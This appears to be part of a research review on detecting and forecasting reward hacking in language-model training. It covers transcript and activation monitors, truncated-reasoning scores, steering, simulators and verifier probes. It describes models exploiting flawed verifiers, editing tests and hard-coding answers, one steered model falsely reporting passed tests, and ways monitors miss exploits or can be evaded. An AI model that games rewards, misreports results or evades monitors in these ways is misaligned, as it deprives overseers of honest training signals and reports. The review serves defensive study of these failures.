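Quan and colleagues trained a detector on known exploits by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on five datasets and testing it on a sixth, repeating this until each dataset had been the test set. The average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895. It improved on five datasets but fell from 0.869 to 0.729 on School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts state a metric the model can exploit. Training the detector by reinforcement learning avoided that fall, but the gain of 0.018 was not statistically significant.

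Detection suffered more when the format changed. A detector trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on new multiple-choice questions but 0.492 on open-ended transcripts, which is no better than guessing. The Auditor also generalized poorly when it was trained on code and tested on sycophancy. A good average score across a task mixture could therefore hide a task on which the detector hardly works.

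### Why most alarms can be false

*RH-Detect* has about as many exploits as honest responses in each category. Exploits are usually much rarer early in a training run, so most alarms can be false, as the Auditor's error rates showed.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 responses are exploits, and a detector catches 90% of exploits and falsely flags 5% of honest responses. It flags 90 of the 100 exploits and 495 of the 9,900 honest responses, so only about 15% of its 585 flags are correct. If 10% of the responses were exploits, 67% of the flags would be correct. With exploits at 1%, half the flags would be correct only if the detector falsely flagged about 0.9% of honest responses, which is lower than any rate in the table.

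*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the thresholds for both activation detectors and language-model judges at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is realistic. The study also simulates weaker monitors by flipping correct labels at random. These simulated monitors probably look less harmful than real monitors of the same accuracy, because a model cannot learn to exploit random mistakes.

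Counting alarms separately for each task can show which task is being exploited. Suppose the 10,000 responses come equally from ten tasks, and all the exploits occur in one. The detector flags 13.5% of responses on that task and 5% on each of the others, so the affected task stands out even though most alarms are false.

Tracking the share of flagged responses over time can help in the same way. If exploits rise from 1% to 5% of responses, the flagged share rises from 5.9% to 9.3%, a difference developers could detect by checking about 1,000 responses each time. But this works only if the false-alarm rate stays constant, and training may alter the style of honest responses enough to change that rate.

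### Measuring how early the reward is secured

A transcript may contain no visible sign of an exploit. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained models with a mathematics verifier that accepted the correct answer or any negative number. One model worked through a problem to reach 22, then gave −22 as its final answer. A monitor that reads the reasoning would find little evidence of the exploit before that final answer.

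Their detector relies on exploits usually taking less work than solving the problem. It measures how much of the written reasoning a model needs before it can earn the reward:

1. Cut the reasoning off at several points, such as after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length.
2. At each point, add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Score the answers with the training verifier. For mathematics, the researchers sample five answers at each point and average their rewards.
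4. Plot the average reward against the share of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve as the score.
5. Flag the response if its score is above the average for the model before reinforcement learning.

For example, an honest response might earn average rewards of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1 with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its reasoning, which average to a rough score of 0.36. A response that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8, 1, 1, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.96. The method requires neither the true reward nor knowledge of the exploit.

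#### Results against a monitor that reads the reasoning

Wang and colleagues compared the method with two language models that read the full reasoning, Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code. They identified exploits by replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one, or by rescoring the response with a repaired verifier. They measured detection with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of exploits caught, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

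When every training problem leaked its answer, the new method reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 on mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. On code, the new method reached about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. F1 depends on how common exploits are in the test, so these figures would be lower in a run where exploits were rare.

Two further experiments are more like a task mixture. In one, described earlier, about a quarter of the mathematics problems leaked their answers. In the other, half the problems used the verifier that accepted negative numbers. Once the model had learned the exploit, the method's F1 rose above 0.8 in both experiments, and the reasoning monitor did worse. But every problem was mathematics, so the experiments don't show whether one threshold would work across different kinds of task.

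The researchers also used the scores to look for an unknown exploit. They sorted responses into two clusters by score and asked a language model how the clusters differed. The model identified the leaked answers, which it failed to do with clusters based on the reasoning monitor. However, the instructions for comparing the clusters gave away much of the answer, because they included the information that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the prompt.

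The monitor was better at catching exploits of the multi-step hints described earlier, because the model wrote out how it decoded them. The two methods could therefore complement each other, with the monitor catching exploits that take more reasoning and the other method catching those that take little.

#### Easy tasks

The method is likely to fail on tasks that require little reasoning. If a model can read a word in a picture at a glance, it can answer correctly wherever its reasoning is cut off, and an honest response gets the same high score as an exploit. Wang and colleagues observed that models relied less on their written reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles with few possible answers. Some of those early answers may be guesses, which a designer might also want to discourage, but the score doesn't distinguish guesses from quick recognition.

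Using a single threshold for a mixture of tasks would make this worse. If honest responses score 0.3 on mathematics and 0.9 on reading text, a threshold set at the average of 0.6 would flag nearly every text-reading response and miss mathematics exploits that score below 0.6. Each task needs its own threshold, preferably set using questions that developers believe have no exploit.

The score can also be distorted if a model keeps writing after it has found the answer, which makes it appear to need less of its reasoning, or if the starting model already exploits some prompts, which raises the threshold. Some exploits can't be scored at all. One test excluded a small coding model because its exploit skipped the reasoning entirely.

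Training a model against any of these detectors can teach it to evade that detector, so a detector's results are easier to trust when they are not used in the reward.

### An internal sign that a task is going badly

Activation detectors look for patterns in the numbers a network computes while it writes, and most learn from labelled exploits. For example, *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains its detector on activations from a language model fine-tuned on reward hacks and from a control version. As with the Auditor, a detector trained this way may partly learn to recognise which version wrote the text.

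In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) noticed that people often cheat when a task is going badly. They looked for a similar state in three open models (Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B), using no examples of hacking.

Each model wrote short stories about 50 ordinary tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data from a corrupted backup. In some stories the work progressed, while in others attempts kept failing. The instructions ruled out emotional language and any direct statement of how the task was going. The researchers then calculated

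task badness direction = mean activation for stories going badly − mean activation for stories going well,

and removed components that also varied in neutral conversations. To measure task badness at a given moment, they calculated how far the model's current activation pointed in this direction, as a percentage of the activation's total size.

As a check, they showed the models a sentence stating how many times a fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures, levelling off at about ten, but not with the number of seconds.

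#### Before and after an exploit

The main experiments used programming tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. Editing the tests counted as hacking. In Qwen, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% over the ten turns before a hack, compared with a rise of 0.2 points in runs without a hack. After the hack, it fell almost to the level seen in runs on a solvable version of the task.

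The rise separated 48 hacking runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. That is well below the AUROC of the best transcript detectors, but it uses only the period before the hack. Live detection would be harder, because the researchers aligned the runs by the turn on which the hack occurred, which nobody knows in advance. A fixed threshold would also work poorly, because 73% of the runs without hacking at some point reached the level at which other runs hacked.

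#### What steering did

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether the state contributes to hacking by adding or subtracting the direction while the model was working, a technique called steering. The table shows Qwen's hack rate on one impossible task. A strength of −0.25 means subtracting the direction at a quarter of the activation's size.

| Steering strength | Hack rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97% |
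| −0.125 | 83% |
| −0.25 | 39% |
| −0.375 | 10% |
| −0.5 | 0% |

On a second task, adding the direction at a strength of 0.25 raised the hack rate from 41% to 87%.

The model stopped hacking in the bottom row because it no longer recognised that it was failing, so this result is not a success. In 13 of 20 runs at that strength, it repeatedly reported that a failing test had passed. At −0.25, the model still noticed the contradictory tests but kept trying honest fixes for longer.

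Steering at −0.25 could have delayed some hacks rather than prevented them. Among runs that hacked, the median first hack moved from turn 45 to turn 62. The number of submissions was limited, so more runs might have hacked with more attempts. Subtracting a "desperation" direction at the same strength lowered the hack rate less, to 64%, and a random direction had no effect. These comparisons suggest the task badness direction matters in Qwen. But the steering was about ten times as strong as the natural rise before a hack, so that rise probably explains only part of the hacking.

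#### Why the models differed

In GPT-OSS, task badness was high in failing runs whether or not they hacked, so it could not identify the hacks. Subtracting the task badness direction on a task with a forbidden answer function lowered hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. However, subtracting one of the two random directions tested lowered it further, to 0.7% (1 of 146 runs), apparently because the model reasoned longer and solved more problems honestly. The reduction therefore can't be credited to the task badness direction.

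Gemma's results were closer to Qwen's on the impossible task, where its hack rate fell from 42% to 20% with negative steering and rose to 56% with positive steering. On a business task where it could copy a competitor's work, steering made no clear difference. The instructions did not forbid opening the competitor's file, and Gemma's reasoning gave no clear sign that it treated this as cheating.

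The researchers suggest that the direction affects hacking only when a model recognises an action as forbidden, and that GPT-OSS differs because it reasons little between actions. Neither explanation is established. The directions, layers, tasks and steering strengths also differed between models, and the best evidence comes from one or two tasks per model.

Even a reliable version would detect only some exploits. It might help when a model fails repeatedly and then replaces the task with a shortcut, but there is no reason to expect a rise when an exploit adds reward to work that is already going well, as writing "silver" did in Prime Intellect's experiment.

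### Forecasting when exploits will dominate

Developers could avoid some exploits by choosing a safer training plan before the run starts. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) describes a simulator that predicts the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are exploits.

For every prompt, the simulator keeps three probabilities, for a correct response, an exploit and anything else. At each step it draws prompts in the planned order, draws imaginary responses using those probabilities, and updates the probabilities for all prompts. In simplified form, the update is

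Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ).

S holds the probabilities, B is the batch of imaginary responses, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor α strengthens or weakens existing behaviour on each prompt, while β adds new behaviour, including exploits learned on other prompts. Deng and colleagues estimate α and β from a few real runs.

The simulator was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model on programming problems where the model could earn full reward by writing a weak test of its own. It then predicted the results of eight training plans for a 4-billion-parameter model. The plans differed in prompt order, learning rate and number of responses per prompt. The simulator's prediction of the median step was off by 11.3% on average, and its ranking of the plans had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ranking.

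Using five real runs of each plan to predict the median of five others gave an error of 23.5%. This shows how much repeated runs vary, and the simulator has an advantage because it averages across 100 simulated runs. One of the eight plans had an error of exactly zero under both methods, probably because exploits never reached half and the last step was counted as the onset. Without that plan, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

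The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. The simulator also needs the starting model's probabilities for each prompt. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems, or about a million responses, while a typical run of the larger model generates roughly 50,000. The method therefore saves the most compute when developers compare many plans from the same starting model.

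#### Choosing prompts and their order

Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four prompt orders, then ran them. On average, exploits became dominant 96.6% later than with four baseline orders, and before that point, a slightly higher share of responses were correct without hacking. The baseline average is fairly easy to beat because it includes an easy-first order that led to early hacking. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until the end, when few correct responses compete with the exploit.

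The starting hack rate poorly predicted when exploits would take over. In Prime Intellect's experiment, by contrast, rarer words generally took longer to spread, but the task was simple and only the rewarded word changed.

The simulator can also rank prompts by how much reinforcing an exploit on each one increases exploits on the others. In the highest-ranked example, the model had hard-coded answers to particular inputs of a grid-colouring problem. Developers could inspect, repair or remove such prompts before training. Comparing a run without the top-ranked prompts to a run without an equal number of random prompts would show how much the ranking helps.

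The same equation could in principle model a mixture of tasks, with β describing how exploits spread between tasks. But the simulator needs earlier runs in which a detector has labelled the exploits, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has identified.

### Estimating exploits too rare to observe

Sampling responses directly is a poor way to measure an exploit with a probability of one in a million. EleutherAI tried importance sampling, which draws from a second source where the exploit is more common and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two sources.

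The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without reasoning. They had this copy write reasoning for the same problems, then had the original model continue from the first few words. If an opening has probability p under the original model and q under the copy, a successful exploit that follows it counts as p/q. For example, if the copy writes an opening 10% of the time and the original writes it 0.001% of the time, each successful exploit counts as 0.0001.

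This estimate is correct on average, but it works badly if the copy rarely writes the openings that most often lead the original model to an exploit. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling found about 3 exploits in 10,000 responses. Later estimates were closer, although some exceeded 1, which is impossible for a probability.

The reasoning helps explain the early error. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 observed exploits contained no words about exploiting or cheating and seemed to arise by accident from ordinary reasoning. The copy's openings, however, were often about exploiting the checker. A monitor looking for stated intentions would have missed many of the same cases.

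The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. Over the first few checkpoints, the trend separated all six cases in which the exploit rate later exceeded 10% from all ten in which it did not. EleutherAI cautions that this test was probably too easy, because most of the negative cases came from models that had not trained on exploits. The main model learned from example exploits, not from reinforcement learning. Direct sampling would also have shown the overall rate rising, so the method would be most useful for the four kinds of exploit that direct sampling did not find until later.

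### Testing what a model has learned about its verifier

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang, who also worked on the Auditor, test for a different early sign, which is whether a model has learned enough about its verifier to exploit it. They divide this ability into judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the verifier will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

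They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on contest problems, using a test program with three known weaknesses. At each checkpoint, they showed the model the same set of wrong solutions that pass the faulty tests and asked about all three abilities. Two language-model judges scored the answers from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of solutions on which the model scored at least 4 for all three abilities.

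The abilities appeared in order, at about steps 27, 47 and 103. The warning score reached 0.35 at step 124, about 40 steps before exploits reached a sustained 25% of responses at step 164. The researchers call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so this lead needs testing on new runs. An exploit rate of 25% is also late to start worrying. When an exploit is already known, as it was here, an alarm could go off once it appears in 5% of responses, without any questions to the model, and the warning score would have a shorter lead over that alarm.

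The warning score helped predict later hacking beyond what the current hack rate showed. Among checkpoints with a hack rate below 5%, the average hack rate 20 steps later was 37% when the score was high and 5% when it was low. The analysis used 200 checkpoints, but checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller.

The model's ordinary reasoning omitted about a third of the explanations of exploits that the questions elicited. Directions in the activations predicted the judges' scores with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 and showed the abilities a few steps earlier. Removing these directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points but also increased ordinary failures.

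A model can have a high warning score without currently hacking. Beigi and colleagues took a model that was already hacking and replaced its faulty tests with accurate ones. Exploits fell from 40% of responses to 3%, while the warning score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the faulty tests after 80 steps, exploits returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. Repairing a verifier mid-run may therefore leave a model that can quickly exploit the next weak verifier. In a task mixture, that verifier might belong to another task, but the experiment used only coding tasks.

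### Images, perceptual rewards and task mixtures

Almost all of the tests above used text, mainly code and mathematics.

| Method | Tested on | Nearest test to a task mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reads the transcript | Code, writing and tool use | Transcripts pooled from six datasets |
| Early answers from shortened reasoning | Mathematics and code | Mathematics problems, some with a flaw |
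| Task badness | Programming and business tasks | None |
| SimHack | Programming | Different orders of the same kind of problem |
| Importance sampling | Programming | Several kinds of exploit |
| Questions about the verifier | Programming | Changes of verifier during training |

None of these methods was tested on a perceptual reward. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) includes a hacking check for models that read images. It tracks a reward model's curve, which falls at first as the trained model makes fewer false claims about the image, then levels off. The researchers argue that a continued fall would have meant the trained model was deceiving the reward model, and that the leveling off is evidence against significant hacking. This is a weak test, because a continued fall could also come from real improvement, and an exploit's effect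 also levels off once nearly every response uses it.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers scores for aesthetics, human preference and agreement with the prompt. These scores assess the finished image, so they are closer to reference checks than to methods that examine reasoning or activations.

Some of the methods developed for text would be hard to adapt to image generation. A diffusion model produces no written reasoning that could be shortened, and a model that draws each picture only once has no series of failed attempts that could raise task badness. SimHack needs a label for each exploit, and labels are hard to assign when people disagree about whether a plain background is a fault. A language model could judge a drawing's transcript, but it would need the rendered picture as well as the code.

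Early answering is more promising for questions about pictures, because developers could combine it with the picture-removal tests described earlier. A model that answers a chart question correctly with almost no reasoning may have read the chart immediately or guessed from the wording. Asking again without the chart would help distinguish these cases, since an answer that depends on the chart should usually change.
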